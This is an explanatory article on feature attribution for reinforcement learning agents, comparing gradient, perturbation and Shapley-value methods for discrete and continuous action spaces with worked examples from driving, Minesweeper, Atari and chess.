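# Feature attribution for reinforcement learning agents with discrete and continuous actions

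## Policies, action spaces and the three families of attribution methods

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. Researchers call the program the agent and everything it acts on the environment. At each step the agent observes the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates how good or bad the current situation is. Such agents play video games and Go, and control robots. Most of them compute their actions with a neural network, and reading the network's weights reveals very little about why the agent chose a particular action.

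Feature attribution is one way to explain such a network. For a single output in a single situation, it gives each component of the observation, called a feature, a number that measures how much the feature influenced that output. This number is the feature's attribution. Researchers first developed the technique for models that classify or predict. Applying it to agents is more complicated because agents differ in what they output, and so in what there is to attribute.

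### States, policies and returns

A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, while an observation may leave some of it out. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching page on the key concepts of reinforcement learning, notes that the notation often uses "state" for both. States are made up of features, such as a speed, a joint angle or the content of a board square.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give the example of an autonomous vehicle that crosses a city by reading a road sign at each junction. The sign has two features, the direction of the destination and the distance to it. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. At the second, it points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. A policy is a rule that maps a state to an action or to a probability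 distribution over actions. The vehicle's policy is to turn the way the sign points.

The vehicle receives a reward of −1 for each turn and an extra 10 on arrival. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Without discounting, the return from the first junction is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in that state and following the policy afterwards. At the first junction, both turns have a Q-value of 8 because the two routes are equally long. At the second junction, a left turn has a Q-value of 9 and a right turn has a Q-value of −1, because turning right takes the vehicle off the map and ends the journey.

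### What the network outputs

The vehicle at the junction has a discrete action space, which is a finite list of actions, here left and right. If the same vehicle also had to hold its lane between junctions by setting a steering angle, the action space for that task would be continuous, and the agent would output a value from a range of real numbers. The last layer of the network differs between the two cases.

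For a finite list, a network that represents a policy directly ends in one number per action, called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$ and the sum runs over every action. If the logits are 2 for right and 0 for left, the vehicle turns right with probability 0.88 and left with probability 0.12. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common way to train such networks. It limits how far each update can move the policy, and it also handles continuous actions.

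DQN (deep Q-network) outputs Q-values instead of probabilities. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their network one output unit for each action, so a single pass scores every action. Their seven Atari games had between 4 and 18 valid actions. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, except for a share of moves that it makes at random to explore.

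None of this carries over easily to the steering angle. As Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) explain in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, a DQN-style agent would have to run an optimisation at every time step to find the best of infinitely many actions. Dividing the range into discrete settings helps only to a limited extent. An arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 combined actions, and fine control needs many more settings.

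Continuous-control networks therefore output the action itself or the parameters of a distribution over actions. In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), introduced by Lillicrap and colleagues, one network maps each state to a single action and a second network estimates that action's Q-value. The agent adds noise to its actions during training but not during testing. One of the test tasks was a racing simulator with acceleration, braking and steering as actions. Some training runs produced a policy that could complete a circuit, and others failed.

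The usual alternative is a Gaussian policy. The network outputs a mean $\mu(s)$ for each action dimension, a standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the spread, and the agent draws its action as

$$a = \mu(s) + \sigma z,$$

where $z$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. With a mean of 4 degrees to the right, a standard deviation of 1 degree and a noise draw of −0.5, the vehicle steers 3.5 degrees to the right. The standard deviation can be a free-standing parameter that is the same in every state, which is how OpenAI builds its teaching version of PPO, or it can be a second output that varies with the state. SAC (soft actor-critic), which rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for high return, normally uses the state-dependent kind.

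### Gradients and perturbation

Every attribution method starts from one scalar, the explained quantity $f(s)$, and either divides it among the features of the state $s$ or measures how it responds to changes in them. For discrete actions, $f(s)$ can be the probability, the logit or the Q-value of a chosen action. For continuous actions, it is usually the mean action, since the probability of any exact value, such as a steering angle, is zero. An agent that outputs steering, acceleration and braking needs a separate attribution for each.

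Gradient methods measure how fast $f(s)$ changes when a feature changes very slightly. The attribution of feature $i$ is the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial s_i$, which can be computed efficiently for a neural network with the same backward pass used to train it. When the features are the pixels of an image, the result is a saliency map, a heat map of each pixel's influence. The plain gradient is limited because it is local. Suppose the vehicle steers 20 degrees back toward the centre of the lane for every metre it has drifted, up to a limit of 30 degrees. At a drift of 2 metres the steering is already at its limit, so a slightly larger or smaller drift changes nothing and the gradient is zero, even though the drift is the whole reason the vehicle is steering 30 degrees.

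Integrated gradients repair this. The method picks a baseline state $b$, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual state, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (s_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + t(s-b)\big)}{\partial s_i}\,dt$$

With a baseline of zero drift, the gradient is 20 degrees per metre for the first three quarters of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 15 degrees per metre, and multiplying it by 2 metres gives 30 degrees, the full steering angle. In general, these attributions add up to $f(s) - f(b)$. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the baseline. Zero drift is an obvious choice for a vehicle in a lane, but a road sign has no equally obvious neutral value.

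Perturbation methods replace a feature with something uninformative (a blurred patch, an average, a random draw), run the network again, and take the change in $f(s)$ as the attribution. They need no derivatives, so they work on any agent that can be queried, even one whose internals are closed. They require about $n + 1$ runs for $n$ features. They also work for features like the sign's arrow, which can't meaningfully change by a very small amount.

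Removing one feature at a time can also miss a feature's influence, as the junction example shows. Beechey and colleagues describe two versions of the vehicle that both turn right at the first junction when they can read the whole sign. Agent A uses only the arrow and picks a direction at random if the arrow is hidden. Agent B turns right if it sees either the right-pointing arrow or the distance of 10 miles, and otherwise picks at random.

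| Features known | Agent A, probability of right | Agent B, probability of right |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For Agent B, hiding either the direction or the distance alone does not change the probability of a right turn, because the other feature is still visible. Perturbing one feature at a time would therefore give both an attribution of zero, although together they raise that probability from 0.5 to 1.

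### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the problem by testing each feature with every possible combination of the other features. They come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. A vote needs a majority to pass, so any two parties can pass it together but none can alone. If the parties join in a random order, the vote passes when the second one joins, and each party is second in a third of the orders. Each party therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3, which means the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as each of the other two.

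To explain an agent, the features become the players. The characteristic function $v(C)$ gives the explained quantity when the agent knows only the features in the subset $C$; each agent's column in the table above is one. The Shapley value of feature $i$, out of a set $F$ of $n$ features, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

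The term in brackets is the feature's marginal contribution, the change from adding it to the features already known. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$.

With two features, the Shapley sum covers only two orders. For Agent B, if the direction becomes known first, it raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, and the distance adds nothing. If the distance becomes known first, it adds 0.5 and the direction adds nothing. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25. For Agent A, the direction adds 0.5 and the distance adds 0 in either order, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. The attributions for a left turn are the same numbers with a minus sign, because any increase in the probability of a right turn lowers that of a left turn by the same amount.

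The two agents behave identically whenever the sign is fully legible, but their explanations differ, only because of what the agents would do if part of the sign were hidden. A trained policy does not define that behavior, so whoever computes the attribution has to make an assumption about it.

The case for Shapley values over other ways of splitting credit rests on four axioms. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the explained quantity with all features known and with none known; for Agent B, 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 − 0.5. Linearity requires that if an agent follows one policy 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, a feature's attribution is the same 70/30 mix of its attributions under the two policies. Symmetry requires equal credit for two features that contribute equally whichever other features are known. Nullity requires zero credit for a feature that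 never changes the explained quantity.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies all four axioms. Nullity does not follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. For example, splitting the total equally among all features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it would give Agent A's distance feature a credit of 0.25 even though that feature contributes nothing.

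Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the formula needs $v$ for every subset of the features, which means four values for the road sign and more than a million for a state with 20 features. In practice people estimate Shapley values, either by sampling random orders or with the regression method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Most early applications to reinforcement learning used their software package, SHAP. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), researchers in those applications ran SHAP directly on a policy or a value function without first working out what the resulting numbers mean for an agent.

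### One decision and many

All the calculations so far explain one decision in one state. The literature calls this a local explanation, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the policy itself.

An obvious way to turn local attributions into global ones is to average them over many states. For Shapley values, this average is a feature's mean contribution. Signed averages can mislead because positive and negative contributions cancel. When Beechey and colleagues hide a feature, they average the agent's behaviour over the states consistent with the features still visible. Under this method, the direction contributes 0.25 to a right turn at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, so its mean contribution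 is zero even though it matters at both. Some cancellation is unavoidable if the baseline with no features known is the agent's average output over the states used to average the attributions, because efficiency then requires the mean attributions of all the features to sum to zero.

Averaging absolute values removes the cancellation but also discards the sign, so the result shows that a feature matters but not which way it pushes the output. Partly for this reason, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which studies an agent for industrial compressed air systems, uses three levels of analysis. It averages SHAP values over many inputs to find consistently important features, plots each feature's attribution against its value to show the shape of the relationship, and breaks down individual decisions. It recommends the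 last for unusual cases, which averages represent poorly. If a vehicle brakes hard in one state out of ten thousand, the feature that triggers the braking will be near the bottom of any global ranking based on averages.

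## What is explained when the agent picks from a list

An agent that chooses from a finite list computes several numbers for each decision, and a feature can change one without changing another. Suppose the vehicle's network gives a right turn a logit of 2 and a left turn a logit of 0, and heavy rain adds 1 to both. The logit for a right turn rises to 3, but its probability stays at 0.88. The rain therefore gets credit in an attribution of the logit but none in an attribution of the probability. Both attributions are correct, but they explain different quantities, so any explanation of the right turn must first specify which quantity it explains.

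### Logits, probabilities, Q-values and the choice itself

An attribution to a logit measures how far a feature raises or lowers the network's raw score for one action. A single logit has no meaning on its own, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If two networks' logits differ by the same amount for every action, and that amount varies with the rain, their policies are identical but their logit attributions differ. Attributing the difference between two logits avoids this problem. That difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two action probabilities (here ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2), so the attribution measures how strongly a feature favours a right turn over a left turn.

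An attribution to an action probability measures how a feature changes the chance that the agent takes the action. For gradients, its relation to the logits is exact:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial s_i} = \pi(a \mid s)\left[\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial s_i} - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,\frac{\partial z_b}{\partial s_i}\right]$$

The bracket compares the feature's effect on the logit of $a$ with its average effect on all the logits, so a shift common to all of them drops out. The drawback is that the result shrinks towards zero when the probability is close to 0 or 1, so a feature that adds support to an almost certain decision gets little credit. For example, with the left turn's logit at 0, raising the right turn's logit from 0 to 1 moves its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 2 to 3 moves the probability only from 0.88 to 0.95.

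Q-values are in units of return, so an attribution for a Q-value measures how a feature changes the return that the network predicts for an action. Much of this change can be the same for every action. A traffic jam on every road out of the junction might lower the Q-values of both turns by 3, which reduces the vehicle's predicted return but doesn't affect which way it turns. As with logits, taking the difference between two Q-values removes these shared effects and leaves only those that affect the choice between the two actions.

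The last candidate is the hard choice, which is 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 if it does not. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in a feature rarely alters which action scores highest. Perturbation methods give a feature credit only if hiding it changes whether the agent takes the action. If hiding a feature cuts the best action's lead from 5 to 0.1, the feature gets no credit, but if hiding it turns a lead of 0.1 into a deficit of 0.1, it gets full credit. A DQN agent that always takes the action with the largest Q-value gives that action probability 1 and the rest 0, so its hard choice and action probability are the same quantity.

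### The discrete policy game

Beechey and colleagues chose to explain the action probability. Their discrete policy game takes one state $s$ and one action $a$, and its characteristic function $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ is the probability that the agent takes $a$ in $s$ when it observes only the features in $C$. If the agent observes every feature, this value must equal the policy's probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. If it observes none, the value is the average probability of $a$ over the states the agent visits. The Shapley values divide the difference between these two probabilities among the features.

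Each action has its own game, so a full explanation of one decision is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each action. Beechey and colleagues used a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares. Each square is a feature and opening it is an action, so a single move can have up to 256 attributions. They mostly show only the column for the move the agent made. In one case they instead show the diagonal, which is each available square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square. These contributions were positive, so the agent was more likely to open a square when it could observe that the square was still closed.

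The columns are not independent of one another. For any set of known features, the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, because an average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. The Shapley formula is linear, so adding up a feature's values across the games gives its value in the game that has the summed characteristic function:

$$\sum_a \phi_i(\tilde\pi_s^a) = \phi_i\Big(\sum_a \tilde\pi_s^a\Big) = \phi_i(1) = 0$$

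The last step follows from nullity. The summed game is worth 1 whichever features the agent knows, so no feature ever changes it.

Suppose the junction has a third exit and that, without the sign, the vehicle goes left with probability 0.3, straight on with 0.2 and right with 0.5. With the sign, it uses only the arrow, which points right, so it turns right with probability 1. The arrow's attributions are then −0.3, −0.2 and 0.5. They sum to zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1. A feature therefore can't make every action more likely, and an attribution to a probability is always relative to the other actions. With two actions, one attribution determines the other, but with three or more, a negative value for one action doesn't show which others became more likely, so the whole row is needed. Gradients and perturbation differences also sum to zero over the actions when the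 explained quantity is the probability, but not necessarily when it is a logit or Q-value.

Adding up a row also fails to summarise it, because the total is always zero. Beechey and colleagues consider weighting each action's attribution by the probability that the agent takes that action. In the example this gives 0.5, which is the arrow's attribution for the right turn. Because Shapley values are linear, the weighted average is itself a Shapley value, for a game whose payoff is the expected action probability. Beechey and colleagues leave open what this average means for an agent.

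Hiding features can also give probability to moves that are impossible in the current state, such as opening a square that is already open. Where their framework requires the agent to act on the averaged probabilities, Beechey and colleagues set the probabilities of impossible moves to zero and rescale the rest. These again add up to 1, so the zero sum still holds.

Minesweeper on 16 squares is close to the limit of exact calculation. The features have 65,536 subsets and the game has about 175,000 states, so a direct calculation for one move and one action has to cover about 11.5 billion combinations of subset and state. For larger problems, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which trains networks to estimate the Shapley values. It is the current method for the discrete policy game at scale.

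It uses two networks for this. The first learns the characteristic function. It receives a state in which some features have been overwritten with a value that never occurs, and it has to predict the policy's probability for an action. It can't do this perfectly, since states that look the same after masking may have different probabilities, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. That average is the value the game needs. The second network takes a state and an action and outputs an attribution $\hat\phi_i$ for every feature. Training reduces

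$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tilde\pi_s^a(C) - \tilde\pi_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

which means that the attributions of the features in $C$ should add up to the change in probability that comes from knowing them. No set of attributions fits every subset exactly in general. If the training draws very small and very large subsets most often, in set proportions, and the attributions have to add up to the right total, then the best fit is the Shapley values. States come from the agent's own experience, and actions come uniformly from the list, so the training gives rare actions as much weight as common ones. A final correction spreads any remaining error in the total equally over the features.

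Beechey and Şimşek considered sampling feature subsets separately for each state instead, but decided against it because the samples cannot be reused for other states and become outdated as soon as the agent learns something new. They prove that their trained networks give exact Shapley values at the global optimum if the networks are flexible enough, a condition that no one can confirm for a real training run. The zero-sum property provides a partial check that takes little computation. The correction fixes each action's total over the features, but it does not force a feature's attributions to sum to zero over the actions. A sum well away from zero therefore reveals an approximation error, although a sum of zero does not rule one out.

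### Blurring the screen

The first explanations of game-playing agents were based on images rather than coalitions. Early saliency maps for Atari agents showed the plain gradient at each pixel and were hard to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) argued that a gradient may point towards images that could never appear in the game. They instead perturbed the image with a local blur, which has a visible meaning.

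Their agents received one greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels at each step and had a memory layer that carried information over from earlier frames. To score the pixel at position $(i, j)$, the method first makes a blurred copy $A$ of the current frame $I$. It then mixes the copy with the original:

$$\Phi(I, i, j) = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M$ is a smooth bump centred on $(i, j)$ with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so the blur is strongest there and fades with distance. A grey square would also remove information, but it would add edges that were not in the game. The blur only makes the content of a region less certain. In Pong, for example, it can smear the ball.

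The method then runs the network on the altered frame, with all earlier frames intact, and compares the new logits $z'$ with the original logits $z$:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b (z_b - z'_b)^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues used logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities. A likely reason is that the softmax flattens near 0 and 1. They scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 perturbed runs per frame instead of 6,400, and enlarged the result to screen size. Their network also estimated the value of the state, and they made a separate map from half the squared change in this estimate. They coloured the policy map blue and the value map red.

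Greydanus and colleagues revised their explanation of a Pong agent after seeing its saliency maps. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching the games, they had thought that the agent first lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen. In the maps, the agent's own paddle stood out while the ball approached, and the ball hardly registered. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves against an opponent that always behaves the same way. This is plausible, but the maps alone do not establish it, because the blur affects only the current frame and the network may have kept track of the ball through its memory of earlier ones.

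A more basic weakness is that the sum over $b$ includes every action and does not single out the one the agent took. Each state therefore gets one policy map, whichever action is being explained. A region that only changes the order of the rejected actions can score as highly as a region that determined the chosen action. The score can be positive even when the policy does not change. If the blur raises all the logits of a six-action agent by 1, every probability stays the same, but the score is 3. Squaring also removes the sign, so evidence for an action looks the same as evidence against it.

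### SARFA

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem with a chess position. White moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen and a rook, and the move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. The white queen on d1 plays no part in this, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays, so methods that measure changes in value mark it as important. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive. This changes the policy as a whole, so methods that measure changes across the whole policy mark the pawn as important too.

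Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), aims to exclude both pieces. It starts from the Q-values before and after a perturbation, in states $s$ and $s'$, and explains the action $\hat a$ with the highest Q-value in $s$. If removing a piece makes some moves illegal or allows new ones, SARFA compares only the moves that are legal in both positions. The first part of the score measures specificity. It turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax and takes the drop in the share of the chosen action:

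$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

A piece that changes all the Q-values by the same amount, as the queen roughly does, leaves the shares alone and gets a $\Delta p$ of zero. The second part measures relevance. It leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the others to obtain $P_{\text{rem}}$, and measures how much their relative standing has shifted:

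$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. $K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative shares, and it falls towards 0 as they are reshuffled. SARFA combines the two parts with a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

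$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

For example, an agent with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 chooses the first action, which has a share of 0.67. Perturbation A lowers the first Q-value to 1. The share of the chosen action falls to 0.42, and $\Delta p$ is 0.24. The other two actions still have Q-values of 1 and 0, so $K$ is 1 and the score is 2 × 0.24 / 1.24, or about 0.39. Perturbation B swaps the Q-values of the two rejected actions. The chosen action keeps its share, so both $\Delta p$ and the score are 0.

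The table compares this with two other scores. One is half the squared change, applied here to the Q-values instead of logits. The other is the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, which Iyer and colleagues proposed in 2018. Perturbation C lowers every Q-value by 1, like a simplified version of the missing queen. Perturbation D raises the Q-value of one alternative and leaves the chosen action's Q-value unchanged, like the missing pawn.

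| Perturbation | Q-values afterwards | Half squared change | Drop in chosen Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| B | 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |

Half the squared change in logits, the score Greydanus and colleagues used, ranks B above A, although B doesn't affect the agent's choice. Puri and colleagues write this score with probabilities instead. That ranks the two correctly, with 0.047 for A and 0.024 for B, but B still gets about half as much credit as A.

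By the stated relevance criterion, row D should get a low SARFA score, since the perturbation affects only an alternative action, yet it scores almost as high as A. Improving the second action reduces the first action's share, which gives a $\Delta p$ of 0.20, while $K$ only falls to 0.94. The harmonic mean hardly responds to $K$ when $\Delta p$ is small, so D would score 0.28 even with a $K$ of 0.5. This does not mean that SARFA failed on the pawn, since a chess position has many more legal moves and the pawn does not stand out in the published map. D also arguably deserves credit, because without that feature the agent would have been indifferent between its first and second options, which makes the feature a reason for preferring the first.

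The softmax makes the score sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 would not change which action is best in any state, but it would raise the score for A from 0.39 to 0.67. The score is also meaningful only if $\Delta p$ is positive. If removing a feature makes the chosen action more likely, that feature is evidence against the action, and the formula can turn negative or divide by zero. SARFA needs only the Q-values and not the network, so Puri and colleagues could apply it to the chess engine Stockfish. They also used Stockfish for their tests with human players.

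### An action for each feature

SARFA explains the chosen action against all the others taken together. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know which action each feature favours. Their behaviour-level attribution starts with any ordinary method $g$, such as integrated gradients, and computes a feature's attribution to the score $f_a$ of every action in turn. It then keeps only the name of the action with the largest attribution:

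$$G(s)_i = \arg\max_a \; g(s, f_a)_i$$

The result is a map of actions instead of numbers. In Pac-Man, food to the north of the agent should get the label "north", and a ghost in the same place should get "south".

Chen and colleagues allow either the Q-values or their softmax as scores, and the choice can change the label. Suppose a small increase in a feature raises the Q-values of three actions at rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0, and their softmax shares are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The second action has the largest gradient if the scores are Q-values. If they are softmax shares, the gradient formula from the start of this section gives 0.095, 0.029 and −0.124, so the first action has the largest gradient.

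Chen and colleagues then use the labels to predict what the agent will do. In the simpler version, each feature within a set distance of the agent counts as one vote for its labelled action, and the action with the most votes is the prediction. The other version weights the votes smoothly by distance. Distance is the number of steps in Pac-Man, the straight-line distance in Space Invaders, and the number of bricks in the way in Breakout. They then measure how often the prediction matches the agent's actual action.

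The distance rule was introduced because attribution maps for Pac-Man often highlighted food and ghosts many steps away from the agent. The rule comes from knowledge of the game, not from the network. If the network does respond to distant food, the rule removes a true part of the explanation because it looks wrong. The voting also ignores how large the attributions are. In the simpler version, a patch of wall that favours "north" by 0.001 counts as much as a ghost next to the agent.

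### Actions coded as numbers

All these methods give each action a score. A shortcut is to run SHAP directly on the action that the policy outputs, and Beechey and colleagues cite seven papers from 2020 to 2022 that do this. This is reasonable for a steering angle, since the average of two angles is another angle. But when the agent picks from a list, each action has to be given a number, and the average of those numbers may not correspond to any action.

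Let 0 stand for left, 1 for straight on and 2 for right. A vehicle that turns left at half its junctions and right at the other half has an average action of 1, so SHAP would take driving straight on as its default, although it never does so. The attributions inherit the problem. By linearity, a feature's attribution to the action number is

$$\sum_a k_a\,\phi_i(\tilde\pi_s^a),$$

where $k_a$ is the number that stands for action $a$. Suppose a feature raises the probabilities of left and right by 0.2 each and lowers that of straight on by 0.4. Its attribution is 0 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0. If straight on were number 0 and left number 1, the same feature would get 0.6. Nothing about the agent has changed except the labels. With only two actions the error is harmless, because the action number then carries the same information as the probability of one of them. It is also harmless if the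 actions have a natural order and spacing, such as five evenly spaced steering angles.

According to Beechey and colleagues, an early paper by Rizzo and colleagues (2019) avoided this mistake by applying SHAP to action probabilities, but it did not specify the distribution that supplied the missing features.

Two related papers on the Atari game MsPacman, which has nine actions, show that the problem persists. Both build on SILVER, a 2025 method for agents with two actions, which groups states by their Shapley values and looks for the boundary between the two groups. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) extended SILVER to nine groups, one for each action, and placed a boundary point between each pair, for a total of 36. With this many groups, a point can lie close to several at once, so its position no longer determines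 which action it represents. They therefore used the trained policy to label each point with an action and fitted simple models to the labelled points. However, the nine groups of Shapley values are not guaranteed to correspond to the nine actions, and 36 points are few for fitting a model with 16 features.

The successor paper, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), drops the groups and the boundary points. It lets each trained agent play 1,000 episodes and records every state with the action the policy took. A neural network reduces the screen to 16 numbers, which serve as the features, and SHAP gives each feature an attribution in each state. Separately, the paper fits three simple substitutes for the policy: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression. The attributions play no part in choosing the training data. They accompany the substitutes as a description of what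 drives the policy. A study with human participants covers the decision tree.

The tree and the logistic regression treat the nine actions as categories. The logistic regression has a separate formula for each action and converts the results into probabilities. In one worked example, action 6 has the highest probability, 0.65, so the model predicts it. The linear regression instead predicts the action's number and rounds it. For another state it predicts 6.76, which rounds to action 7. Such a number means little. In the recorded data, the PPO agent takes only actions 0, 6, 7 and 8, but a prediction halfway between 0 and 6 would give action 3, which this agent never took.

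Qian and colleagues let the substitutes play the games, which in effect tests the coding. The figures show each substitute's return as a share of the original PPO agent's return.

| Game | Actions | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | 9 | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner | 18 | 107.0% | about 0% |
| LunarLander | 4 | 99.1% | −258.1% |

The comparison is fairer than one with the decision tree, because both models are built from weighted sums of the same features. It is still not entirely fair, because the logistic regression has a set of weights for each action and so can fit the data more flexibly. But LunarLander has only four actions, so a shortage of weights alone is unlikely to explain such a large collapse there. Qian and colleagues themselves call it "ill-posed" to predict the numbers assigned to discrete actions with a single continuous output.

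*ReShap* directs this warning at the linear regression, but it applies equally to the paper's attribution formula for policies that output a single action, which averages the actions themselves. The paper's other formula, for policies that output probabilities, averages the probability of an action, as in the discrete policy game. The paper explains how to read the sign of an average over actions only for an agent with two actions, numbered −1 and 1, where a positive value means that the feature favours action 1. With nine actions in no particular order, a positive value would mean only that the feature favours actions with higher numbers.

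## What is explained when the agent outputs real values

Steering angles can be meaningfully averaged, unlike the numbers that label discrete actions. But an agent that outputs an angle has no list of scored options, so the quantities used to explain a discrete choice have no direct counterpart.

### Probability and log-density

A Gaussian policy gives a continuous distribution over steering angles, so the probability of any exact angle is zero in every state. Attribution divides a change in the explained quantity among the features, and this probability never changes. Explaining the probability of a small interval around the angle avoids this problem, but the attribution then depends on the interval's width. For example, with a mean of 4 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 degree, the vehicle steers within half a degree of the mean with probability 0.38 and within 2 degrees of it with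 probability 0.95.

The obvious substitute is the logarithm of the probability density, which PPO and SAC compute during training anyway. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, its gradient with respect to feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial s_i} = \frac{a - \mu(s)}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\partial \mu(s)}{\partial s_i}$$

The first factor depends on the noise in the sampled action. The second is the feature's effect on the mean action, which is what an explanation should contain. Suppose the vehicle has drifted 0.2 metres to the left and steers back by 20 degrees per metre, so its mean action is 4 degrees to the right. If the noise takes the action to 4.5 degrees, the log-density gradient for the drift is 10. At 3.5 degrees it is −10, and at exactly 4 degrees it is 0. The drift has the same effect on the steering in all three cases, but the noise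 determines whether it seems to count for the action, against it or not at all. If the agent acts without noise, its action is always the mean, and every feature gets zero in every state.

Replacing the feature instead of taking a gradient gives a nonzero score, but not a much better one. Suppose the agent takes the mean action of 4 degrees. Setting the drift to 0 moves the mean to 0 degrees and lowers the log-density of the action by 4²/2 = 8. Setting the drift to 0.4 metres moves the mean to 8 degrees and also lowers the log-density by 8. The score reflects how far the mean moved but not in which direction. It also depends on the exploration noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees instead of 1, both drops would be 32, although the mean steering is the same.

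### The continuous policy game

Beechey and colleagues therefore attribute the mean action itself. In their continuous policy game, the characteristic function is the mean action when the agent knows only the features in $C$:

$$\tilde\mu_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

$S$ ranges over the states the agent visits, so the formula averages the mean action over visited states that share the known feature values. It gives $\mu(s)$ when every feature is known and the agent's average action when none is. The Shapley values divide the difference between these two among the features, in degrees if the action is a steering angle. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other function of the known features predicts the full policy's mean action with a lower mean squared error. The Shapley values are again the only division that satisfies the four axioms.

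The linearity axiom now has a slightly different meaning, as it concerns a single Gaussian policy whose mean is a weighted blend of two other means, not an agent that alternates between two policies. The difference matters when the two means are far apart. An agent that steers 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right with equal probability has the same mean action as one that always drives straight, so an attribution of the mean does not distinguish between the two.

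Hiding a feature can produce the same kind of average. A vehicle that passes an obstacle on whichever side is free has a clear mean action when it observes the obstacle's position. When that position is hidden, the left and right swerves average to driving straight ahead, into the obstacle. This average still works as a baseline for measuring contributions, but it is not an action the agent would take.

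The definition covers only Gaussian policies with a fixed variance, but the same calculation works for a deterministic policy such as DDPG's, whose mean action is its output. In that case, the calculation is identical to Qian and colleagues' formula for averaging actions.

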